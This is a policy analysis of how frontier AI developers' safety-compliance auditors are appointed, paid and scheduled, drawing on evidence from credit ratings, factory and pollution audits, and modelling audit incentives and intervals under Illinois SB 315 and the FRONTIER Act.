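The experiment split 56 agents among three kinds of pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. The agents also advised one side in a sale, which is different from auditing. Still, agents on a fixed fee adopted their client's view even when they had a financial reason not to, and a rule about fees would probably not prevent that.

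Small concessions can also lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why Andersen approved Enron's accounts. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, it accepts something slightly worse, because objecting would call the earlier decision into question. By the third year it is approving a clear violation, and by the fourth it is helping to hide one. The phrase "substantially complied" in SB 315 is loose enough to allow the first concession easily.

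| Channel | Does a ban on result-dependent fees stop it? |
|---|---|
| Bonus for a clean report | Yes |
| Fear of losing the client | No |
| Sale of other services | Only an explicit bargain tied to the result |
| Shopping for a lenient auditor | No, unless the auditor earns its fee only by giving the desired answer |
| Control over scope and access | No |
| Confidentiality terms | No |
| Hope of a job with the developer | No |
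| Shares in the developer | No, but the separate ban on financial interests should |
| Unconscious bias | No |

### What honesty costs the auditor

Suppose an audit firm has found a violation and cares only about money. Let V be the profit it expects from the developer in future years, and d the amount by which a bad report raises the chance of losing that business. If the firm conceals the violation, let e be the chance that someone later exposes it, and L what exposure would cost the firm. The firm reports truthfully if

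e × L ≥ d × V.

A bonus for a clean report would add to the right-hand side. Banning fees that depend on the result would remove the bonus but would not change d × V.

Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from the developer and expects to keep it as a client for five more years, so V is $5 million. Suppose also that a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, and that concealing a violation carries a 5% chance of exposure. Reporting the violation then has an expected cost of $2 million (0.4 × $5 million), so the auditor reports it only if exposure would cost at least $40 million ($2 million ÷ 0.05).

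Most of that $40 million would have to come from the auditor's other clients. If each of them is also worth $5 million and half would leave after a scandal, each adds an average of $2.5 million to L, so the auditor needs at least 16 of them for honesty to pay. A firm with 40 other clients stands to lose $100 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, its expected loss is $5 million, so it reports the violation. If it had only four other clients, it would stand to lose $10 million, an expected loss of $0.5 million, and would keep quiet.

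An ordinary accounting firm can easily have 16 other clients, but there are too few frontier AI developers for a firm that audits only them to do the same. Such a firm would also struggle to replace a client that left, and the remaining developers would probably all have heard about the bad report. If the auditor also makes $2 million a year from consulting for the same developer, V rises to $15 million and the auditor needs 48 other clients.

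A large accounting firm that took up AI auditing would have much more to lose, but the partner in charge of the audit might not. Moore and colleagues point out that a partner's career can depend heavily on one account even when the firm's survival doesn't. They add that people facing a certain loss often prefer to gamble on a larger, uncertain one. Some auditors might therefore hide a violation even when the calculation favours reporting it.

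### Evidence from other industries

Credit rating agencies are a close comparison because they also judge complicated products for the companies that pay them. In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) studied the ratings that Moody's, S&P and Fitch gave to securities backed by mortgages and other loans between 1999 and 2011. Banks and other issuers often gave one agency much more business than another, so the researchers could check whether the same issuer got better ratings from the agencies it used most. They converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors would typically demand at those ratings, and allowed for late loan payments, guarantees and other signs of risk.

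Across 1,404 pairings of a deal and a rating agency, a one-standard-deviation increase in shared business (roughly fourfold) was associated with a 41% better deal rating. For an average deal, that means 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of implied extra interest instead of 10. The effect was larger for very complex deals and in the boom years from 2004 to 2006. Frontier AI is also complex and in a boom, which is a reason for concern.

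The study measures only whether agencies favoured some issuers over others, so it would miss any excess generosity shown to all of them. It also can't fully distinguish agencies that inflate ratings for their best clients from issuers that give more business to agencies already rating them well. Rating agencies typically collected their fee only if they issued the rating. A ban on result-dependent fees would probably stop that practice, so the distortion could be smaller under a fixed fee.

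A study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 supports the same conclusion. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that from 2000 to 2008, structured products were Moody's largest source of revenue and defaulted much more often than other bonds with similar ratings. This is weaker evidence about the effect of payment, because these products were also unusually hard to assess.

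*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a smaller effect in nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. After controlling for differences between suppliers, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before. Who paid mattered about as much as the team's gender mix, as teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams.

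Short and colleagues mainly studied other influences and included payment as a control variable. Nobody assigned the payer at random, so suppliers may have paid for different kinds of audits, or paid when they had less to hide. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence because it changed payment and other conditions at random. Another limitation of the study is that a count of violations gives a blocked fire exit the same weight as a missing form.

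If the 8% figure is taken at face value, though, k is about 0.08, far below the 0.4 assumed in the running example. The penalty needed to deter a $20 million gain would then be about $43 million instead of $67 million. There are reasons to expect a higher k in frontier AI, including the small number of clients and the vague standards, but nobody has measured it.

The evidence on whether payment biases financial auditors is inconclusive. Moore and colleagues list several studies in which high consulting fees seemed to bias auditors and several that dispute this. They also concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors reduces audit quality. Bias is hard to detect partly because almost every audit ends in a clean opinion, and an outsider can't easily tell a lenient audit from an honest audit of an honest company. *The Integrity of Private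 Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of several kinds of monitoring, finds more leniency when the monitor has a long relationship with the firm, can sell it other services or faces more competition. The finding on competition weighs against some lawmakers' hope that a larger supply of AI auditors will bring better audits.

Enron is the best-known audit failure. Andersen, its auditor, had an internal group to hold the firm's auditors to high standards, but Andersen's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron. The correction that brought Enron down cut its reported profits by $650 million. The case shows that the threat of ruin does not always keep an auditor honest, and that an internal check is weak if senior managers can override it. It doesn't show how often audits fail, or that fees caused this failure. It is hard to prove that fees caused any one failure,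 which Moore and colleagues compare to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer.

The Boeing 737 MAX case is less relevant to audit fees than people sometimes suggest. The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed Boeing employees to do some certification work on its behalf, including for the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The case is a warning about relying on people to judge their own employer's work, but it offers little evidence about fees because those people were employees, not an outside firm competing for a contract. The agency had also delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer.

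### How outside evaluators of AI work today

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. Assessors with more access usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Standards for these arrangements are still at an early stage, which lets developers influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Brundage's co-authors include staff at METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, so some of them know such arrangements first-hand. Some also work for organisations that could benefit from a larger market for audits.

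Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually private, so a reader of a published evaluation often can't tell whether the developer paid for it or whether the evaluator was free to publish without permission. Developers also decide what to say about outside tests in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and say that alternative payment models should be "urgently explored".

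Refusing payment would not make an evaluator fully independent. A non-profit funded by donations still needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and it may be reluctant to publish findings that would stop the developer from inviting it again. In the inequality above, V can be the value of continued access instead of profit. A government institute has the same problem if developers give it access voluntarily. The access duty in SB 315 reduces this problem, but only for the auditor that the developer has chosen that year.

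### The case for developer-paid auditors

Defenders of the current approach argue, with some justification, that private auditors bring skill, speed and access that a public body may lack. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) draw on nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and on earlier research. They accept that the most independent auditors, including public bodies, may be less efficient and flexible than private ones. They also estimate, very roughly, that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI.

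Switching to an independent auditor may not help if that auditor is less skilled. In the running example, a developer-paid auditor has a 0.3 chance of catching a violation. A public auditor who is always honest but finds only a quarter of violations has a 0.25 chance. With k at 0.4, the independent auditor must be at least 60% as good at finding violations as the developer-paid one for the switch to be worthwhile.

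Independence does not guarantee good work. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) found in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones when checking its business partners. However, those auditors worked for the buyer, which had reason to want to know about problems, and not for the companies they were checking. The result supports using auditors who answer to someone with such a reason, which is different from letting the audited company pay.

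The argument that reputation disciplines auditors is weaker, because it depends on e and L, which both look small in frontier AI. A wave of defaults eventually exposes generous credit ratings, and a bankruptcy often exposes false accounts. But if a developer skips a test for dangerous biological knowledge and no disaster follows, outsiders who see only a redacted report may never find out. Efing and Hau also suggest that when a few issuers deal repeatedly with the same rating agencies, reputation may matter less to an agency than keeping a key client. Auditors of frontier AI have even fewer potential clients.

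Skill and speed are better arguments for letting the developer choose its auditor, but they mostly concern who does the audit. A specialist firm knows just as much if someone else appoints it. The developer might cooperate less willingly with an auditor it didn't choose, so the law would have to guarantee the auditor's access instead of leaving it to a contract.

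## Choosing who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

A legislature can stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. The best evidence on the effects of doing so comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where auditors measure air and water pollution at the dirtier factories three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested a new way of hiring those auditors.

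### The Gujarat experiment

Under the existing scheme, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, subject to rules that looked strict. The regulator certified every audit team and recertified it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

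The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the audit rules covered. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
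4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly about plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining.

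About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly over. This suggests that more honest auditors would not change much in Illinois while its largest penalty is $3 million.

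The results also give a rough idea of how much k, the chance that an auditor is compromised, can depend on the hiring system. Back-checks found that 44% of readings in the old system were over the limit, and auditors hid about 65% of these. In the new system they hid about 14%. With the running example's other assumptions unchanged, deterring a $20 million gain would take a penalty of $114 million if k were 0.65 and $47 million if it were 0.14. Nobody knows whether AI auditors would respond as strongly to a change in the hiring system.

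### What the experiment cannot show

Plants in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers have two clues, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when accuracy pay began. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those audits too.

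Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. So a legislature that copies only one part can't count on the full 80% reduction. Gujarat's regulator adopted two of the parts, random assignment and back-checks, in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study.

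Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second team can sample the same chimney and get a comparable number, while two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework. Back-checks would work best on questions with definite answers, such as whether a test took place before a release.

The number of companies matters too. About 40 audit firms served the Gujarat plants, so an auditor had many other potential clients. With ten AI developers and three auditors, random assignment would soon send an auditor back to the same developer, and the auditor's staff would know which companies might hire them next. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with the auditors.

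Under the old system in Gujarat, plants chose their auditors from a list certified by the government, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act proposes for very large developers. Certification did not keep those auditors honest when the regulator rarely checked their work.

### Four ways to appoint and pay an auditor

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in Illinois, audits can start without a new licensing office or public money. The developer can also pick a firm it trusts with its secrets. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm can qualify by bringing in specialists. But the developer has no particular reason to pick the most demanding qualified firm, and price competition may push fees below the cost of a thorough audit, as it did in Gujarat.

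A list of licensed auditors excludes the weakest firms. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for an IVO licence would have to submit a plan setting out its proposed tests and methods and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. But applicants would write their own plans, so a developer could compare them and hire the IVO whose methods suited it best. An IVO that depends on fees from AI developers also seems unlikely to be fully independent of their industry. The regulations would have to set how much of its income may come from them.

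A third option is for the regulator to assign the auditor and charge developers a levy to pay for it. If ten developers each needed a $3 million audit every year and the regulator back-checked two of the audits at the same cost, the total would be $36 million a year, or $3.6 million per developer. Developers would lose most of their financial influence over the auditor, but the regulator would gain some, and it might prefer auditors that are cheap or that avoid embarrassing it. Choosing at random among qualified firms would reduce this problem. A developer should still be able to object to a firm for a good reason, for example if the firm advises a competitor.

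Assigned auditors may face more resistance, so they need a strong legal right of access. Illinois law already grants most of that right, and according to Wilson Sonsini, it covers even the unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes.

A public body could do the audits itself. It does not depend on keeping developers as clients, and its staff can hold security clearances, which may be essential for judging whether a model helps with weapons. But it would have to compete with AI companies for specialists while paying government salaries. It would also be exposed to political pressure, especially if ministers or presidents saw the developer as a national asset.

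| | Developer chooses and pays | Developer chooses from licensed list | Regulator assigns, levy pays | Public body audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from developer | Weak | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Skill | Varies; developer decides what it needs | Licence sets a minimum | Licence sets a minimum; regulator can match skills to cases | Strong in weapons and security, hard to staff elsewhere |
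| Access | Easiest to negotiate | Needs legal backing | Needs strong legal backing | Needs strong legal backing |
| Security | Developer picks a firm it trusts | Regulator can vet firms | Regulator can vet firms | Clearances and secure premises |
| Cost to the state | Very low | Licensing staff | Low if the levy covers everything | High without a levy |
| Capacity | Can start soonest | Waits for licences | Waits for licences and a levy | Slowest to build |

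For compliance audits, the best choice seems to be to have the regulator, not the developer, assign the auditor from a list of licensed auditors. Checking records does not require a public body, and companies that spend $1 billion on AI can afford the levy. A public body seems more useful for back-checks and for assessments that depend on classified information about weapons.

### Additional safeguards

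The earlier condition for honest reporting, e × L ≥ d × V, compares an auditor's expected loss from exposure (e × L) with the business it expects to lose by reporting a violation (d × V). One way to reduce d × V is to appoint the auditor for a fixed term that the developer can neither cancel nor renew. A bad report then can't reduce the auditor's future income from auditing that developer, so d is zero unless the auditor hopes to sell the developer something else. This would work even if the developer chose the auditor, though the developer could still look for a lenient firm.

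The effect of rotation, which forces a developer to change auditors after some years, is less certain. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported slightly fewer violations in factories when a member had been there before, which supports changing auditors. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of readings were false, probably because an auditor known for honesty would have lost business at other plants as well. Congress left mandatory rotation out of its 2002 reform of US company auditing, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of it.

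A new auditor also needs time to understand the developer. Suppose an honest auditor finds 40% of violations in its first year and 50% after that. Changing auditors every year would then be worthwhile only if it reduced k from 0.4 to below 0.25. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about the client is costly. Three years seems a reasonable starting point for frontier AI.

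Limiting the share of revenue an auditor can earn from one client makes it less dependent on that client, but such a limit is hard to apply with so few developers. If no client could provide more than 15% of an auditor's revenue, a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven of them. Ten developers with one auditor each could therefore support only one such firm. The limit would favour large accounting firms, which can meet it easily because they have thousands of other clients. It should also apply to the share of the lead partner's pay that comes from one client.

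The simplest way to extend share-ownership rules to individuals is to bar anyone who owns shares in a developer from auditing it, and probably from auditing its close competitors, until they sell the shares. Investments in pooled funds with a small holding in a developer could be exempt.

Cooling-off periods, which limit movement between developers and auditors, should apply in both directions. A one-year ban on the lead auditor joining the developer would be a modest restriction, but a five-year ban on everyone who worked on the audit might discourage specialists from becoming auditors.

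If the auditor sends its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act requires of IVOs, the developer cannot control when officials see it. The developer can still press for changes to a draft, so a law could require the auditor to keep every draft it shares, with the developer's comments, and give them to the regulator on request.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary back-check an audit by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce or validate its findings. Together with loss of licence, back-checks could make honesty profitable even for an auditor with few clients. Suppose the regulator back-checks 20% of audits and finds half of the violations that auditors have hidden. This raises the chance of exposure from 5% to 15%, so exposure has to cost the auditor only about $13 million, instead of $40 million, for honesty to be profitable. If an exposed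 auditor would lose its licence, and its other clients are worth $5 million each, three other clients are enough. The earlier example, without back-checks or a licence to lose, required 16.

But the threat has to be believable. With only two licensed auditors, revoking one licence would leave half the industry without an auditor, so the regulator may look for a milder response. Temporary suspension, a ban on taking new clients or a fine would give it more options.

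Liability could also raise L, but the bill removes most of it. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a plaintiff suing over a death or serious injury proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the law and official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the section on IVOs sets fines only for developers.

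It is reasonable to give auditors some protection from lawsuits, because few firms would accept a $3 million audit that could lead to a $50 billion lawsuit, and few insurers would cover them. But full immunity for negligence seems too generous. Capping an auditor's liability for negligence at several times its fee would give it a financial reason to be careful while keeping the work insurable.

### How existing clauses deal with the developer's influence

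California has the most detailed US rules on who may audit AI. Under AB 1405, auditors who assess whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law must register by January 1, 2029, according to a summary on Mondaq. They must turn down audits where a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Auditors are asked at registration which California laws they audit under, so AB 1405 may not cover an audit done for Illinois.

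SB 813, which California's governor signed on the same day, creates a voluntary credential for IVOs. They must report each year on funding sources that could affect their independence. A company's use of an IVO's audit would be relevant to a lawsuit over harm from its model but would not settle it. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit and to want a favourable one.

Outside AI, Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have provided other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide them in the 12 months after it. It also can't audit the same company under the article for more than ten consecutive years.

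| Source of influence | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, IVOs | California AB 1405 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee depends on result | Banned | Left to regulations | General objectivity test | Banned |
| Fear of losing the client | No rule | No direct rule; loss of licence pushes the other way | No direct rule | Ten-year limit only |
| Sale of other services | No express rule | Left to regulations | No audits of the auditor's own work | Related services banned for 12 months before and after |
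| Shopping for a lenient auditor | No rule | Choice limited to licensed bodies | Choice limited to registered auditors | Tests of expertise and ethics |
| Control over access | Access duty, but developer can restrict copying | Access duty; report must describe material limits | Report must describe limits | Company must cooperate and not hamper the audit |
| Shares held by audit staff | Unclear | Left to regulations | General objectivity test | General ban on conflicts of interest |
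| Hope of a job with the developer | No rule | Left to regulations | No express rule; 12-month limit covers past jobs | No express rule |

The FRONTIER Act's independence rules for compliance auditors are much the same as Illinois's, but the auditor must also report any conflicts of interest its staff have and its procedures for managing conflicts. These disclosures let readers discount a suspect audit, but the developer can still hire the same auditor again.

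Under all of these texts, the audited company still chooses its auditor. The EU rule is the strongest on consulting, and California's is the strongest on past employment. For IVOs, much depends on regulations that the Under Secretary has not written. If those regulations only repeat the Illinois rules, the licence and the direct report to government will be the main improvements.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could claim that a developer had redacted too much of an IVO's report, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redaction. Illinois could add a similar process without changing who hires the auditor.

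### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a larger role for private bodies. A government would set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them. Every covered AI company would have to hire one. These regulators would compete to find better ways of detecting danger, and might have the power to fine their clients. The hope is that they could keep up with AI better than a government agency writing detailed rules. In the IVO system, each body similarly proposes its own methods for meeting a government standard.

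Competition could also produce more lenient regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how payment affects the result. A private regulator first chooses whether to spend 1 unit on good tests. In the main example, this investment raises its chance of catching an unsafe company from zero to 60%. AI companies see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to develop safely. Unsafe companies work faster but risk a disaster, and they have to slow down if the regulator catches them. Over time, companies and regulators tend to copy whoever is doing better.

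The model compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators. Under one, "bounty incentives", a regulator gets 1.2 units only if it catches an unsafe company. When a regulator invests 1 unit in good tests, companies see the tests and behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the unit. A regulator that doesn't invest breaks even. Regulators therefore learn not to invest, and companies behave as if there were no regulation.

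Under "vigilant incentives", the government always pays the 1.2 units but takes them back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. A good regulator deters its clients from behaving unsafely, so it keeps the payment and makes 0.2 units after costs, while a careless one loses the payment. Investing in good tests is therefore worthwhile whenever the payment exceeds their cost. Many regulators in the simulations do invest, although some become careless when companies have been safe for a while.

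The result seems to conflict with the inspection game, where a larger reward for catching violations reduced them. In that game, the inspector's choice is secret, so companies must decide whether to comply without knowing it. Bova and colleagues instead assume that companies can first see how good the inspector is. That may be closer to reality for an AI developer, which would probably know a good deal about its auditor's methods, especially if it had chosen the auditor. They add that bounties could tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations.

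Bova and colleagues also compare private regulators with a government that regulates directly and is just as good at detection. In the model, direct regulation prevents more unsafe behaviour but slows companies down when society would gain from faster development. They favour the market partly because private regulators stop investing when they can't deter companies. However, they find that over-regulation stops being an important concern when the harm to outsiders is large enough. Frontier audits are meant for such risks, so the model gives less reason to prefer a market for them.

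It also has 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more than the frontier industry has, and it leaves out collusion. It assumes that the government can discover what a private regulator missed, but without back-checks or some other source of information, a careless regulator keeps its payment.

The FRONTIER Act has something close to a vigilant incentive. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. This gives an IVO a reason to look hard for problems and document them. But an IVO also needs developers to hire it, and they may prefer a less thorough one. Having the regulator assign IVOs to developers would remove that conflict and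 keep the incentive to find problems.

### Are there enough auditors?

One objection to strict independence rules is that too few people could meet them. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them work for a developer, used to work for one or own shares in one. If a law excluded them all, developers might have to wait years for an audit, or get one from someone who understood little about the models. The House bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

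The shortage is a good argument against long cooling-off periods and broad bans on share ownership, which reduce the number of available auditors. Assigning auditors, paying them from a levy, giving them fixed terms and sending their reports straight to the regulator do not exclude anyone, so a government worried about capacity could start with these safeguards.

Staffing may also be manageable, at least for compliance audits. If the $3 million for each audit covers six people for a year at $500,000 each, ten audits and two back-checks would need 72 people. Many of them would read records and interview staff, which experienced auditors from other industries could do. Adequacy assessments need more specialists, and the six-monthly schedule for IVOs would increase demand.

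Firms can share those specialists. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment if it remains responsible for the whole, and subcontractors must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. A regulator could apply the strictest rules to the people who lead and sign the audit, and let a specialist with a disclosed past connection to the developer give technical advice without deciding the findings.

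Pay and working conditions also affect how many auditors are available. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, and Duflo and colleagues attributed this partly to higher fees. AI specialists are much scarcer than pollution auditors, so a levy may have to fund training and salaries close to what developers pay. Until there are enough specialists, the regulator could waive particular rules, publish its reasons and set an expiry date for each waiver.

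## Choosing the interval between audits

Even an independent auditor will miss some violations, and a violation that begins the day after an audit will go undetected until at least the next one. More frequent audits reduce both problems, but they cost more and take up more of the time of the few specialists who can do them. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act both require annual compliance audits. The federal bill allows at most six months between reports on an IVO's adequacy assessments.

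### What repeated audits find

An honest auditor with a detection rate of q = 0.5 misses a given violation half the time. If the violation is still there at the next audit, and that audit is a fresh attempt, the chance of missing it both times is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The chance that at least one of n audits finds it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

This assumes an honest auditor. If the developer keeps the same auditor, and there is a chance k that the auditor is compromised throughout, the chance that n audits lead to a report is

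(1 − k)(1 − (1 − q)^n).

At k = 0.4, this never exceeds 60%, however many audits the law requires. One audit by an honest auditor (50%) does better than two by an auditor that may be compromised (45%).

| Number of audits | Honest auditor | Same auditor each time, k = 0.4 | New auditor each time, k = 0.4 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 45% | 51% |
| 4 | 94% | 56% | 76% |
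| 10 | 99.9% | just under 60% | 97% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that one auditor's honesty is unrelated to the next one's. A developer that looks for lenient auditors will tend to replace one with another, so the result would be closer to the column before it. Appointing auditors independently lowers k and so raises the 60% ceiling, which extra audits can't raise.

Even an honest auditor's misses may not be independent from one audit to the next. Suppose half of all violations are obvious from the records and the other half leave no trace the auditor's methods can detect. The detection rate is still 0.5, but the first audit finds everything that the tenth would. Repeating audits helps most when each one differs from the last, for example because a new team interviews different employees or tests different safeguards.

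The evidence also has to last. Poor security around model weights may continue for years, so every auditor has a chance to notice it. Skipping a test before a release is a single event that later auditors can discover only from old records. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require very large developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and the materials behind them for at least five years. The equivalent clause for compliance audits mentions only the report. A legislature that wants later audits to catch what earlier ones missed should also make developers keep the underlying test logs and let auditors reopen earlier years.

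### A formula for the interval

The best interval balances the cost of audits against the harm from violations that nobody has found yet. The steps are:

1. If audits take place every T years and each costs C, they cost C/T a year.
2. A violation is equally likely to begin at any point between two audits, so the average wait for the next one is T/2.
3. An honest auditor needs 1/q attempts on average to find the violation. The first comes after T/2 and each further attempt adds T, so a violation lasts (1/q − 1/2)T on average.
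4. If λ violations begin each year and each does harm h for every year it continues, violations that an honest auditor would eventually find do (1 − k)λh(1/q − 1/2)T of harm a year. A compromised auditor never reports the rest, so the interval makes no difference to them.
5. The total of steps 1 and 4 is smallest when the two amounts are equal, which gives

T = √(C / ((1 − k)λh(1/q − 1/2))).

Suppose C = $3 million, λ = 0.5 (one new violation every two years) and h = $20 million. All three values are assumptions, not estimates. The harm h falls on the public and is unrelated to the developer's gain g, which is also $20 million in the running example.

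If audits are perfect (q = 1 and k = 0), the best interval is 9.3 months. If an honest auditor finds only half of the violations, the best interval falls to 5.4 months. If there is also a 40% chance that the auditor is compromised, it rises to 6.9 months.

Weak detection and compromised auditors have opposite effects on how often audits should happen. A weak but honest auditor will probably find a violation eventually, and more frequent audits make that happen sooner. A compromised auditor won't report the violation at any audit, so the more likely it is that the auditor is compromised, the less each audit is worth and the fewer are worth buying. Preventing compromise still matters, because a longer interval saves money but the public still suffers all the harm from the violations that compromised auditors hide.

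The next table compares intervals at q = 0.5 and k = 0.4. It leaves out the harm from violations that a compromised auditor hides, since that harm is the same in every row.

| Interval | Audits per year | Harm per year | Total per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $12.0 million | $2.3 million | $14.3 million |
| 6 months | $6.0 million | $4.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 6.9 months | $5.2 million | $5.2 million | $10.4 million |
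| 12 months | $3.0 million | $9.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 24 months | $1.5 million | $18.0 million | $19.5 million |

Anything from six months to a year is close to the best on these numbers. Waiting two years is clearly worse.

The formula adds up the harm from each violation separately, which is reasonable only if violations seldom overlap. The example meets this condition only loosely. At an interval of 6.9 months, a violation lasts about ten months before an honest auditor finds it, and a new one begins every two years on average. If a second violation did no extra harm while the first continued, the best interval would be about a year.

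A larger h shortens the best interval, which is inversely proportional to the square root of h, so four times as much harm halves it. If a continuing violation did $500 million of expected harm a year, which is plausible when the violated safeguard protects against a catastrophe, the best interval would be about six weeks. Nobody has measured h or λ for a frontier developer, so we can't use the formula to determine whether Illinois should have chosen six months instead of twelve. The formula also treats λ as fixed, although frequent audits should deter some violations.

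Maintenance engineers face much the same problem with machines that can fail without anyone noticing. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) presents a method for choosing the interval that minimises the combined cost rate of inspections, replacements and undetected downtime, and for recalculating it after each inspection from the current age of the components. A regulator could similarly use each year's findings to revise its guesses for λ and q.

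### Fixed and random dates

A fixed annual date is easy to plan for and easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether the developer missed it, but it also lets the developer know when nobody will be looking. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses this problem for automated monitors that each check a system at intervals. For the same total number of checks, evidence of a problem builds up at the same average speed under any schedule, but the schedule affects the longest gap and how easily someone can time a violation to fall inside it. The paper recommends regular slots with a random date inside each.

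The most unpredictable option is a "memoryless" schedule, in which the chance of an inspection tomorrow does not depend on how many there have been or how recent the last one was. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes this as clearly desirable for an inspection plan. The drawback is that some gaps between audits can be long. With one audit a year on average, there is a 14% chance of going two years without one. From a randomly chosen day, the average wait for the next audit is a year, compared with six months under a fixed annual date, because the day is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

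| Schedule averaging one audit a year | Longest gap | Average wait for the next audit | What the developer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 12 months | 6 months | The exact date |
| Random date within each calendar year | Just under 24 months | 7 months | No more audits this year, once one has taken place |
| Memoryless | No limit | 12 months | Nothing |

Auditing on a random date each year, instead of a fixed one, removes most of the predictability and adds only a month to the average wait between a problem arising and the next audit. A small chance of a second audit in the same year would remove the remaining predictability.

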